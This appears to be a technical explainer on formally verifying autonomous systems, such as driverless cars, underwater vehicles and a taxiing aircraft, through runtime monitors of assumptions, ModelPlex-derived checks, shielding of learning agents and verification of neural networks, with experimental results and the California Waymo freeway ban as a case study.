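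The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. One was an underpowered car that had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One assumption concerned each system's position and, for the car, how noisy its sensors were. The other was that the system moved as the model predicted. The researchers sometimes broke the second assumption by making the hill steeper or jamming one of the underwater vehicle's fins. They recorded 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle.

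Each score below is the probability that a monitor gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second assumption only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two confidences | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The product was better than either monitor alone, but for the underwater vehicle it was only slightly better than the first monitor. A method that learned from joint recordings of both monitors scored 0.92 on that vehicle, though it gives up the advantage of developing each monitor separately.

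The product also overstated safety in some cases. When the researchers grouped its outputs into ten bands, it overestimated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in the worst band for each system. They then recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence. This removed the overestimate for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car, because one of the car's monitors became less cautious where it was already most confident. This is a serious weakness because an operator would rely on high confidence to let the system continue. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision on safety.

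### What an alarm means

When one of these monitors detects a broken assumption, the proof no longer applies, but the violation may be harmless. A driver who presses both pedals at once might break an assumption without putting anyone in danger. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing dangerous violations from acceptable ones is an important problem they have not addressed.

How well an alarm predicts danger depends on the assumptions being monitored. In Ruchkin and colleagues' experiments, only 18% of the car's runs and 6% of the underwater vehicle's were safe when the assumptions failed. Broken assumptions were a strong sign of danger partly because the researchers had extended their models step by step to cover as much safe behaviour as they could still verify. If they had proved safety only for perfect sensors, the monitor would have raised an alarm almost all the time,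 and its alarms would have predicted very little.

The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because a monitor checks only the assumptions that someone wrote down, and only against what it can observe. The cruise control monitor reads the agent's beliefs, so it finds no violation if the camera misses a stationary lorry. Similarly, a faulty sensor that reports the rover's mast as open would satisfy the rule that the command to open the mast succeeds.

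A monitor can detect that an assumption has failed even if engineers did not foresee the cause. The assumption that an underwater vehicle moves as its model predicts can fail because of a jammed fin, a strong current or a damaged propeller, and one monitor may detect all three. Ruchkin and colleagues count this as an advantage of their approach over methods that need a complete list of hazards. However, the monitor can detect only problems that affect something it measures. A current too weak to disturb the vehicle's motion noticeably could still carry it towards an obstacle over several minutes.

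The right response to an alarm depends on when it occurs. During testing, engineers can correct the assumption, generate a new model and repeat the proof. If the agent no longer meets its requirement, they have found a design fault before anyone relied on the agent. The modified cruise control would have failed this way, because its requirement is false without the assumption about drivers.

During operation there is rarely time to repeat the proof. The system can switch to a simpler backup controller, perform a recovery manoeuvre or ask a person for help. An underwater vehicle might abandon its mission and surface so that its owners do not lose it. The proof for the backup must not rely on the assumption that failed. If the vehicle has a jammed fin, a recovery plan that requires a sharp turn is useless. Monitoring therefore has to identify which assumption failed, and this is easier with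 a separate monitor for each one.

### Operational design domains and the Waymo restriction

Makers of driverless cars state their broadest assumptions as an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend a car to drive itself. It may cover types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. In a guarantee of the form "if the environment satisfies φ, the behaviour satisfies ψ", the domain is part of φ. It is usually much less precise than the assumptions in a formal proof. For example, "freeways in dry weather" does not specify how other drivers behave.

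A car must also recognise when it is about to leave its domain. Some boundaries are easy to detect, because a map shows which roads are freeways. Others are temporary, and the car has to detect them from cones, signs or the behaviour of other vehicles.

From 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous vehicles on the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May, after which the department imposed restrictions and corrective measures. The department called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".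 The ban was to last until Waymo showed that it had corrected the problem.

Waymo went further than the order required and suspended freeway rides throughout the United States. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had offered them in five areas. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second time that year the company had halted freeway rides in California over safety problems.

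The case is relevant whether or not Waymo uses formal models of freeways. The department was mainly concerned about construction zones, but it removed all freeways from the conditions in which the cars could operate. A narrower ban on entering construction zones would have depended on the cars recognising each closure and responding correctly, and they had repeatedly driven into closures even after the corrective measures. A ban on freeways is much easier to enforce, because the company can program it into the cars' route planning, but it also keeps the cars off the many miles of freeway where nobody is working.

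## Checking motion against proved physical models, and choosing between several

The rules in the cruise control and Curiosity examples cover the order of events, but not how far a car rolls between two decisions. The drone model had a similar limit, because it checked safety only at grid points, not along the path between them. To cover that movement, engineers use a hybrid system, a model in which software makes decisions at separate moments and the physical state changes continuously in between. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) model robots this way in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, where the software picks an acceleration or a steering angle and differential equations describe the movement that follows.

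### Proving that a moving car stays safe

Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving requirements on hybrid systems. It describes a system as a short program that can contain differential equations.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v := e | Set v to the value of e. |
| v := ∗ | Set v to any real number. |
| ?F | Continue only if F is true. |
| {p′ = v & F} | Let p change at rate v for any length of time, as long as F stays true. |
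| a; b | Do a, then b. |
| a ∪ b | Do either a or b. |
| a∗ | Repeat a any number of times, including zero. |

A safety claim in this logic usually has the form

A → [(ctrl; plant)∗] S.

Here A describes the permitted starting states, "ctrl" the software's decisions, "plant" the physical motion and S the safe states. The square brackets mean "after every run of". The formula means that a system that starts in a permitted state will be in a safe state after any number of rounds of control and motion. A run may stop partway through a movement, so the formula covers every moment, not only those when the software makes a decision.

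Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a deliberately simple car on a line. Its position is p, its controller sets the velocity v directly, and it must keep p above zero. The controller runs at least once every T seconds. The two parts of the model are:

- ctrl: v := ∗; ?(p + T·v > 0)
- plant: t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}

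The controller may choose any velocity that would leave the car's position, p, positive after T seconds. The claim is that if T and p are positive at the start, p stays positive however long the car drives.

The proof needs an invariant, a condition J that holds at the start, still holds after each round of control and motion, and implies safety. For this car, J is that p and T are positive. J still holds after each round because the car's position t seconds after a decision, p + v·t, stays positive. If v is zero or positive, the car gets no closer to zero. If v is negative, the car is closest to zero at t = T, and the controller has already checked that this position is positive.

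A search through states could not finish this job, because the car has infinitely many possible positions. The proof covers all of them and every value of T. Mitsch and colleagues likewise prove their robots safe for every top speed at once. Such proofs need a suitable invariant, which a person or program must find. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for this logic, can find some invariants automatically, but engineers often have to help. The prover must also settle the arithmetic left at the end of a proof, which can take too long when there are many variables.

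The result is still a statement about a model. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that an engineer could take a proved model of a bouncing ball, rename the file "car" and run the proof again. The proof would succeed without making any car safer.

### Turning the proof into monitors

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, address this problem by deriving monitors from the proved model. Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, sets out the derivation in a lecture:

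1. Engineers prove the safety claim for the model.
2. They write x for the measured values before a step and x⁺ for the values after it. The question is whether the model has at least one run that leads from x to x⁺. In the logic this is ⟨ctrl; plant⟩(x = x⁺), where the angle brackets mean "after some run of".
3. KeYmaera X tries to prove this formula before the system has measured anything. It works through the model piece by piece, so a choice between climbing and descending becomes two separate cases. It can't complete the proof, because the answer depends on the measurements. What remains is an arithmetic condition on x and x⁺.
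4. That condition is the monitor. During operation, a program inserts the measured numbers and works out whether the condition is true.

The method produces a model monitor when it is applied to the whole step. This monitor checks whether a movement that has just happened fits the model. The method can also be applied to "ctrl" alone to produce a controller monitor, which checks whether a decision is allowed under the model before the machine acts on it.

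For the simple car, the controller monitor requires p + T·v⁺ > 0, where v⁺ is the velocity the controller proposes. It also requires that the decision leave the position unchanged and reset the clock. Suppose p = 5 m and T = 1 s. A velocity of −4 m/s passes because 5 − 4 = 1, but −6 m/s fails because 5 − 6 = −1. A monitor that checked only the safety requirement, p > 0, would not flag −6 m/s until the car had reached zero.

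The controller monitor assumes that the car will move at the chosen velocity. Suppose the controller chooses −4 m/s and the sensors put the car at 2.5 m half a second later. The model allows only 3 m at that time, so the model monitor reports a violation. The car is actually moving at −5 m/s and would reach 0 m at the end of the second, even though the decision passed the controller monitor's check.

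If every step passes, the proof applies to the real journey. The car starts in a permitted state, and each successful check shows that the model could have made the same move. The car is therefore always in a state that the model can reach, and the proof shows that all such states are safe. This argument depends on the monitor being correct, so ModelPlex also proves that the monitor's arithmetic condition implies the formula in step 2. Engineers who wrote the condition by hand could easily leave out a case.

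As with broken assumptions, a violation may be harmless. Platzer proves that a dropped ball never rises above its starting height, assuming it loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball might land at 4 m/s and rebound at 3 m/s. The monitor would report a violation at the first bounce, even though the slower rebound keeps the ball further below its starting height.

### Allowing for imperfect motion

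No machine follows a differential equation exactly, so a model monitor that demanded an exact match would raise an alarm at almost every step. One solution is to put the expected error into the model. If the car's true velocity can differ from the chosen one by up to δ, the plant allows any rate between v − δ and v + δ, and the check before each decision becomes

p + T·(v⁺ − δ) > 0.

Platzer calls this a prediction monitor, because it checks every state the system could reach by the next decision. With δ = 0.5 m/s, the car at 5 m may still choose −4 m/s, which leaves it at 0.5 m in the worst case. It may no longer choose −4.6 m/s, which the simpler check would have allowed.

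The monitor may not know the true position either. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to sensors with bounded errors. If the car's sensor can be wrong by 0.3 m, the monitor has to treat a reading of 5 m as 4.7 m. Each allowance makes the guarantee apply to more real situations but leaves the controller with fewer permitted actions.

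How engineers write the model also affects how many actions it permits. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot in a corridor that may drive only if its distance from the nearest obstacle is at least ε·V, where V is its top speed and ε is the longest time between decisions. If V is 1 m/s and ε is 0.2 seconds, the robot must stop when it is 15 cm from an obstacle, even though it could safely move forward at 0.1 m/s. A condition based on the chosen speed, like the one for the simple car, would let it keep moving. Prebet and colleagues recommend permitting as many actions as the proof allows.

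VeriPhy turns such a model into machine code. In each round, the code runs an untrusted controller and checks its decision, substituting a safe action if the check fails. It then checks whether the sensed motion fits the model. Computers round numbers, so the code calculates with ranges that contain the exact values. A chain of proofs in several theorem provers connects the model to the machine code. Bohrer and colleagues ran the code on an ordinary commercial robot.

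This work addresses the kind of gap between a verified design and the code around it where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. Some of the gap remains, because the guarantee still relies on the core code of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines), on the programs that solve the arithmetic, and on the untrusted controller being unable to overwrite the monitor's memory.

### What the fallback can guarantee

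When a check fails, a monitor between the untrusted controller and the machine hands control to a simpler, trusted backup. This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. It lets engineers use a controller that is too complicated to verify, as long as they can verify the monitor and the backup. ModelPlex adds proofs for the monitor and checks the physical motion as well as the controller's decisions.

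Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper includes a theorem for each kind of failure. If the controller proposes a forbidden action, the fallback replaces it before anything moves, and the system stays safe. For the simple car, the fallback could be to set the velocity to zero, which is always permitted while p is positive.

The theorem about motion that does not fit the model is much weaker in practice. It shows that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had acted at the start of the step in which the violation occurred and the motion had then followed the model. But a monitor detects the violation only from its effects, after the step has happened. The proof that the fallback is safe also relies on the model, which the motion has just violated.

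Suppose the car is on a slope that adds −1 m/s to every commanded velocity, so it moves at −5 m/s instead of −4 m/s. The monitor detects the mismatch at 2.5 m and commands a velocity of zero. The car then rolls backwards at 1 m/s and reaches position zero 2.5 seconds later. If the engineers had known that the error could never exceed 1 m/s, they could have used +1 m/s as the fallback and kept enough distance for it to work. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no safety guarantee is possible without a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Without that limit, the monitor can still give the earliest available warning, but the fallback is only a best effort.

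### A neural network on the motorway

Controller monitors are particularly useful for learned controllers, because engineers do not have to describe the controller in the model. Platzer estimates that writing out the decision table of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, would have produced a program with about half a trillion cases.

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a challenge problem set for the ABZ conference in 2025. A neural network drives a car in a single lane and chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. The model contains the network's car and the car in front, which may accelerate or brake however it likes within its physical limits. Let x₁ and v₁ be the position and speed of the network's car and x₂ and v₂ those of the car in front. The main condition for safety is

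x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B),

where b is the braking that the network's car can always achieve, B is the hardest braking of the car in front, and L is the length of a car. It means that if both cars brake now, the one behind stops at least a car's length short of the one in front. Before holding its speed or accelerating, the car also has to allow for the distance it will cover, and any speed it will gain, before its next decision.

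For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, b is 4 m/s², B is 8 m/s², each car is 5 m long, and the network decides every half second.

| Action until the next decision | Distance required between the cars' positions |
|---|---|
| Brake | More than 30 m |
| Hold speed | More than 40 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | More than 48.2 m |

The researchers used KeYmaera X to prove that a controller following these rules never hits the car in front, however long the trip. They then used a program to search for situations in which the network would choose a forbidden action even though a safe one was available. They also used a monitor to apply the rules while the network drove in a simulator.

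The first network performed well in ordinary simulated traffic but crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car in front braked hard. Its training had included few emergencies because the simulated drivers rarely braked sharply. The researchers trained a second, smaller network in traffic with more emergency braking and started 80% of its training runs in states from which it could still avoid a crash. The second network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a hard-braking car in front. The search found thousands of faults in both networks.

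| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs with hard braking ahead | 996 | 0 |
| Regions of unsafe decisions found by the search | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes reproduced from those regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes reproduced from those regions, hard braking ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The columns do not allow a fair comparison of the networks. The search covered two cars for the first network and up to five for the second, and the second had an easier task because its own brakes always worked at full strength. The reproduced crashes also do not show how often either network would crash, since the researchers started those runs from situations they already knew to be bad. The second column is still a good argument for verification. A thousand runs without a crash show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 0.3%,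 and the search found thousands of failures that those runs missed.

The researchers tested two ways of correcting the first network. One replaced any forbidden action with braking. The other, called justified speculative control, took the highest-ranked of the network's three actions that the rules allowed. Both eliminated the crashes in 1,000 runs with hard braking ahead and roughly tripled the network's average score on the simulator's measure of good driving. The two methods scored the same, although only the second ever held the car's speed.

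These experiments also showed how hard it is to make a model and a simulator agree. In the simulator's original configuration, the "brake" command lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. The researchers had to train new networks with a different setting. Even then, the simulated motion departed from the model so often that a full model monitor would have switched off justified speculative control most of the time. They replaced the full monitor with a check that the car was still in a state covered by the proof.

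With that replacement, the proof no longer carries over to each simulated step as described above. The absence of crashes is good experimental evidence for the rules, but it doesn't demonstrate the complete ModelPlex guarantee. The simulator was also sometimes wrong. In 221 of the cases found for the second network, the car crashed even when it braked immediately, which the proof rules out. These crashes happened because the simulator calculates motion in steps, and they disappeared when the researchers made the steps smaller.

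### Starting with several models

All these methods rely on one model being right. Engineers may instead have several possible models of a system without knowing which is correct. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) proposes a method for this case in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward.

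The system starts with a finite set of models, each with its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Discard every model whose monitor rejects the last observed movement.
2. List the actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining models allow.
3. Let the learning program choose an action from this list, carry it out, and learn from the reward.

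Suppose the simple car is at 5 m and its controller chooses a velocity once a second, but nobody knows how strongly the motor responds. The true velocity may be 1, 1.5 or 2 times the chosen one.

| Model | Velocities allowed at 5 m | Predicted position one second after choosing −2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1 | Above −5 m/s | 3 m |
| Factor of 1.5 | Above −3.33 m/s | 2 m |
| Factor of 2 | Above −2.5 m/s | 1 m |

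At first the car may choose only velocities above −2.5 m/s, because its choice has to be allowed under all three models. It chooses −2 m/s and ends up at 3 m. Only the first model predicted this position, so the car discards the other two. From 3 m it may now choose any velocity above −3 m/s. If it had kept all three models, the limit would have been −1.5 m/s.

If the car had chosen a velocity of zero, it would have learned nothing, because all three models predict that it stays at 5 m. Fulton and Platzer therefore describe a second version of the algorithm that sometimes requires an action for which the models make different predictions. The action must still be safe under all the remaining models. If each wrong model can be ruled out by a safe action in every state, the probability that only the true model remains approaches one as the system keeps running.

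### The conditions of the safety theorem

The safety theorem assumes that the original set contains an accurate model with a valid proof, and that in every state at least one action is allowed under all the remaining models. Under these conditions the system is always safe, even if it never identifies the true model. An accurate model fits every movement, so the system never discards it. Every action the system takes must therefore be allowed under that model, and the model's proof guarantees that the action is safe. Wrong models that remain in the set make the system more cautious than necessary, but not less safe.

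Both conditions can fail. One model might require a car to brake for an obstacle ahead, while another forbids braking because a lorry behind cannot stop. No action satisfies both, so the theorem does not apply. Adding models makes it more likely that one of them is accurate, but also makes such conflicts more likely.

If the set contains no accurate model, the observations may eventually contradict all of them. The published algorithm allows an action when no remaining model forbids it, so it would allow every action once no models remained. An engineer using it would need to add a rule that hands control to a fallback before the set is empty. Sensor noise could also lead the system to discard an accurate model, unless the models include enough tolerance for error.

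The choice of models is therefore crucial. Fulton and Platzer generate them by changing an existing model together with its controller and proof, so that each new version is also verified. One change adds an error term to the motion, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. They also generate models from scratch, by deriving simple equations of motion from recorded runs and constructing a controller and a proof to match. The proof shows that the controller is safe if the equations are right, but not that the recorded runs were representative, a problem that also affects learned probabilities.

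In the main experiment, a simulated car followed another at a safe distance while an unknown factor, different in each episode, changed the effect of its accelerator and brakes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no safety violations. It avoided 204 crashes that occurred with justified speculative control and earned more reward. Justified speculative control applies its safety check only while the surroundings behave as its single model predicts, so it had little protection when the unknown factor made that model wrong.

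In the second experiment, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian, who might stay on the pavement or step onto the crossing. The system restored its full set of models at the start of each task, because evidence about the intersection doesn't help predict what the pedestrian will do. This is safe only if the next task can start safely from every state in which the previous one can end.

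The experiments support the theorem but do not test its most demanding condition, that the true model is in the set, because the researchers made sure it was. They also translated the monitors into Python by hand, which could reintroduce errors that VeriPhy was built to exclude.

### Shielding a learning agent

A method called shielding also restricts a learning program to safe actions. Fulton and Platzer describe a version by Alshiekh and colleagues that starts from a safety requirement in LTL and an abstraction of the environment. A program uses these to work out which actions could lead to a violation, and the shield blocks them. The learning program chooses among the rest without needing any information about safety, and the shield works without information about reward.

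The abstraction determines what the shield blocks. In the first rover model, every attempt at a leg could leave the rover stuck, so a shield that enforced "always (not stuck)" with this model would forbid all driving and keep the rover at waypoint 0. Jansen and colleagues extended the approach to relax restrictions when they prevent progress. An abstraction that omits possible outcomes is more dangerous than an overly cautious one. If it leaves out the slide from waypoint 5 to waypoint 4, the shield will not prevent an action that causes the slide.

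Fulton and Platzer's method can be seen as a shield with several candidate models, which becomes less restrictive as observations rule some of them out. A shield can also learn its rules from experience. Prebet and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2022 method by Shperberg, Liu and colleagues, which adds safety rules after actions have had catastrophic effects. Such a shield needs no model in advance, but it can't block a type of accident until one has happened. That is acceptable in a simulator, provided that the simulator produces the accidents that matter. In the motorway simulator, other drivers rarely braked hard, so a shield would have had few chances to learn rules for hard braking.

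Engineers also have to decide whether to switch the shield on during training or only afterwards. Platzer compares these options for ModelPlex monitors, and the same considerations apply to other shields. If the monitor operates only after training, the program may perform worse, because it learned without a monitor overriding some of its choices. If the monitor also operates during training, the program stays safe while it learns. It often learns faster too, because it gets immediate feedback that an action is dangerous and doesn't have to work out which action caused a later crash. But it may come to depend on the monitor, and it gains no experience of the situations the monitor prevents. Platzer suggests letting it explore those situations in simulation.

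## Systems that perceive or act through neural networks

The neural network that drove on the motorway received the cars' positions and speeds as numbers. Many autonomous systems also use a network to estimate these values from camera images, so a wrong estimate can cause errors in both the controller and its monitor.

A common example, described in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), is an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a photograph of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft, which must stay within 8 m of the centreline and keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line.

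Nobody can write a specification for TaxiNet in terms of its input. Each photograph consists of 216,000 colour values, and engineers have no formula for calculating the correct distance from them, which is why they need the network. The requirement "recognise a pedestrian" has the same problem. Nobody can model the input exactly either, because one position on the taxiway produces different photographs in sunshine, in rain, at dusk or with fresh skid marks on the ground. Checking every possible image is also infeasible, because with the usual 256 levels per colour value, the number of images has about 520,000 digits.

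### What a network verifier proves

A trained network is at least an exactly defined function. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron calculates a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Given a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, a neural network verifier tries to prove that

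f(x) is in Y for every x in X.

For an image classifier, the input set X often contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each colour value, and the output set Y contains the outputs that give the same label as the photograph. The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time without an answer.

Many verifiers work by passing bounds through the network layer by layer. Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is their sum. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the neurons can't both equal 1 for the same x. A verifier can tighten it in two ways:

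- It can split the input range at zero. In each half, one of the neurons is always 0, so the output is at most 1.
- It can keep track of how each neuron depends on x. The first neuron never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and the second never exceeds (1 − x)/2, and these limits add up to exactly 1.

The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition for neural network verifiers, combines both techniques. Splitting takes more computation, because n neurons that may each be zero or positive can give up to 2ⁿ cases.

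In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe how the organisers scored seven tools on 25 sets of problems, awarding 10 points for each correct answer and deducting 150 for each wrong one. The networks varied widely in size.

| Networks in the competition | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
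| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to what verifiers can handle, because the difficulty also depends on the region X. Some of the VGG-16 problems, for example, let only a single pixel change. Transformers, a newer design, are harder to verify, so the transformer problems use networks cut down to two or three layers. These networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

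A successful proof covers only one photograph and slight variations of it. The transformer problems allowed each colour value to change by one level out of 255, and dusk changes a photograph of a taxiway far more than that. The proof also shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If TaxiNet places the aircraft 3 m too far left in one photograph, a verifier might prove that it makes nearly the same mistake in every slight variation. Whether a mistake takes the aircraft off the taxiway depends on the controller, the aircraft's position and the network's later estimates.

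Researchers can train a second network to generate the images, so that verification covers more than small neighbourhoods. One of the competition's taxiing problems joins such a generator to the perception network and controller. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then check whole ranges of positions at once. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include snow, for example. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses a learned model to verify a taxiing aircraft and has to evaluate separately how faithful that model is.

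A system can also account for disturbed images while it runs. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a filter that calculates a set of positions and headings the aircraft might have, given an image disturbance up to a given limit, and corrects the steering if necessary. In a simulation with images of only 8 × 16 pixels, an attacker's small changes drove the aircraft off the runway without the filter but not with it. The filter took 0.032 seconds per step, fast enough for taxiing, but it protects only against disturbances within that limit.

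### Verifying everything except the network

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave the network out and calculate what the rest of the system needs from it to be safe. They divide the system into M₁, which contains the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂, which contains the camera and the network. If M₁ is safe whenever an assumption A holds, and M₂ always satisfies A, the whole system is safe. The weakest such assumption forbids no more than necessary, so M₂ satisfies it exactly when the whole system is safe.

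In the smallest version of the taxiing model, the aircraft is in the left, centre or right band of the taxiway and points left, straight ahead or right, so the network has nine possible estimates. The centre band extends 2.7 m on each side of the line. The controller responds to each estimate with "go straight", "turn left" or "turn right". For example, it turns left if the estimate is "right band, straight ahead".

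Before calculating the assumption, the researchers checked M₁ with perfect estimates, to find any errors in the controller itself. There were none. A program then calculated the assumption as follows:

1. Let the estimates take any value at any time, and add an error state for leaving the taxiway or turning too far.
2. Hide everything except the estimates, because the running system doesn't know the aircraft's true position.
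3. Work backwards from the error state. If the system can move from some state to an error before the next estimate arrives, treat that state as an error too.
4. For each sequence of estimates, keep track of all the states the system could be in. If any of them is an error, forbid the sequence.
5. Allow all other sequences, including those that could never occur in this system.

The resulting monitor has seven states, one for each combination of band and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. The table shows what happens in each state for each command that an estimate can lead to.

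| Aircraft in the model | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | No change | Left band, pointing left | Right band, pointing right |
| Right band, pointing right | Violation | Right band, pointing straight | Violation |
| Right band, pointing straight | No change | Centre, pointing left | Violation |
| Centre, pointing left | Left band, pointing left | Violation | Centre, pointing straight |
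| Left band, pointing left | Violation | Violation | Left band, pointing straight |
| Left band, pointing straight | No change | Violation | Centre, pointing right |
| Centre, pointing right | Right band, pointing right | Centre, pointing straight | Violation |

If the aircraft is on the centreline and a wrong estimate makes it turn right, the monitor allows the turn because the aircraft can still recover. But the next estimate must make it turn left. If it doesn't, the monitor stops the system before the controller can carry out the command, and a pilot could take over.

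The monitor does not need the aircraft's true position because the modelled aircraft always responds to a command in the same way, so its starting position and the commands so far determine where it is. The monitor therefore depends on an accurate model of motion. If a real aircraft turns less sharply than the model predicts, perhaps on a wet surface, the monitor loses track of its position and may allow a command that takes it off the taxiway.

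The calculation also works with much finer divisions. With 101 bands instead of three, the network has 303 possible estimates and M₁ has 92,709 states, but the assumption has only 301 states. The program calculated the assumption in 82 seconds on a laptop.

A safe monitor may still be useless if it keeps stopping the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 photographs from Boeing and used PRISM to calculate the probability that the monitor would intervene. This probability approached 1 as the journey grew longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. With the error rates in their published code, the monitor has about an 8% chance of stopping the aircraft within its first two decisions. The figure is high partly because, with three wide bands, a single wrong turn takes the aircraft from the centre to an outer band, where the next mistake counts as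 an error.

Engineers can also use the assumption before deployment. If the program keeps the true positions instead of hiding them, it can produce requirements for individual photographs. For example, when the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right, the network may output any of the three estimates that make the controller turn left. An ordinary accuracy test would accept only one of them. A network that met all these requirements on every image would keep the modelled aircraft safe, but testing can check only a sample of images. Boeing is using the requirements to help decide what the network has to do. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, training networks on the requirements, since a network may learn better if it isn't penalised for harmless mistakes.

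### Replacing the camera and network with measured errors

The weakest assumption allows for arbitrarily bad estimates. *Closed-loop Analysis* instead uses TaxiNet's measured error rates to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues compared the network's estimates with the true values for the same 11,108 photographs. For the heading, they found:

| True heading | Photographs | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
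|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the distance from the centreline, divided into five bands. The two tables replace the camera and the network, so the system becomes a Markov chain that PRISM can analyse like the rover's. The size of the chain depends on the number of possible estimates, not on the size of the network, so the method works for networks far too large for a verifier to handle.

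For an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the correct command is "go straight". According to the two tables, the controller issues this command with probability 0.61, "turn right" with probability 0.27 and "turn left" with probability 0.12. If the aircraft turns right, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again at the next decision, which takes it past 35 degrees. The probability of turning too far within two decisions is therefore about 1%. These figures depend on the model's simplifying assumption that errors in distance and heading are independent.

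The model also assumes that the photographs represent those the aircraft will take in operation, and that conditions do not change. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by measuring the errors separately for Boeing's bright and dark photographs. TaxiNet put the heading in the correct category for 91% of the bright photographs but only 54% of the dark ones.

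They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would exceed either limit, 8 m or 35 degrees, within 40 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, and they assumed the worst case for the remaining probability.

| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of exceeding a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
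| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| All photographs combined | All photographs combined | 0.307 |

The combined figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark. It also doesn't describe a realistic mixture of the two, because the combined model chooses the lighting again at every step, and real lighting doesn't switch between day and night within seconds. If Boeing had supplied more dark photographs, the computed risk would have risen without any change to the aircraft, the network or the airport.

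In a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu responded to the worry about unrepresentative data by saying that a system should at least be safe in the average case. That is a reasonable minimum requirement, but meeting it isn't enough to approve a system, as the figures for bright and dark conditions show.

As with simulated runs, margins of error don't solve the problem, because they account only for sampling error. They do matter for mistakes that don't appear in the data. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 photographs, so the probability of this mistake in the model is zero. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%.

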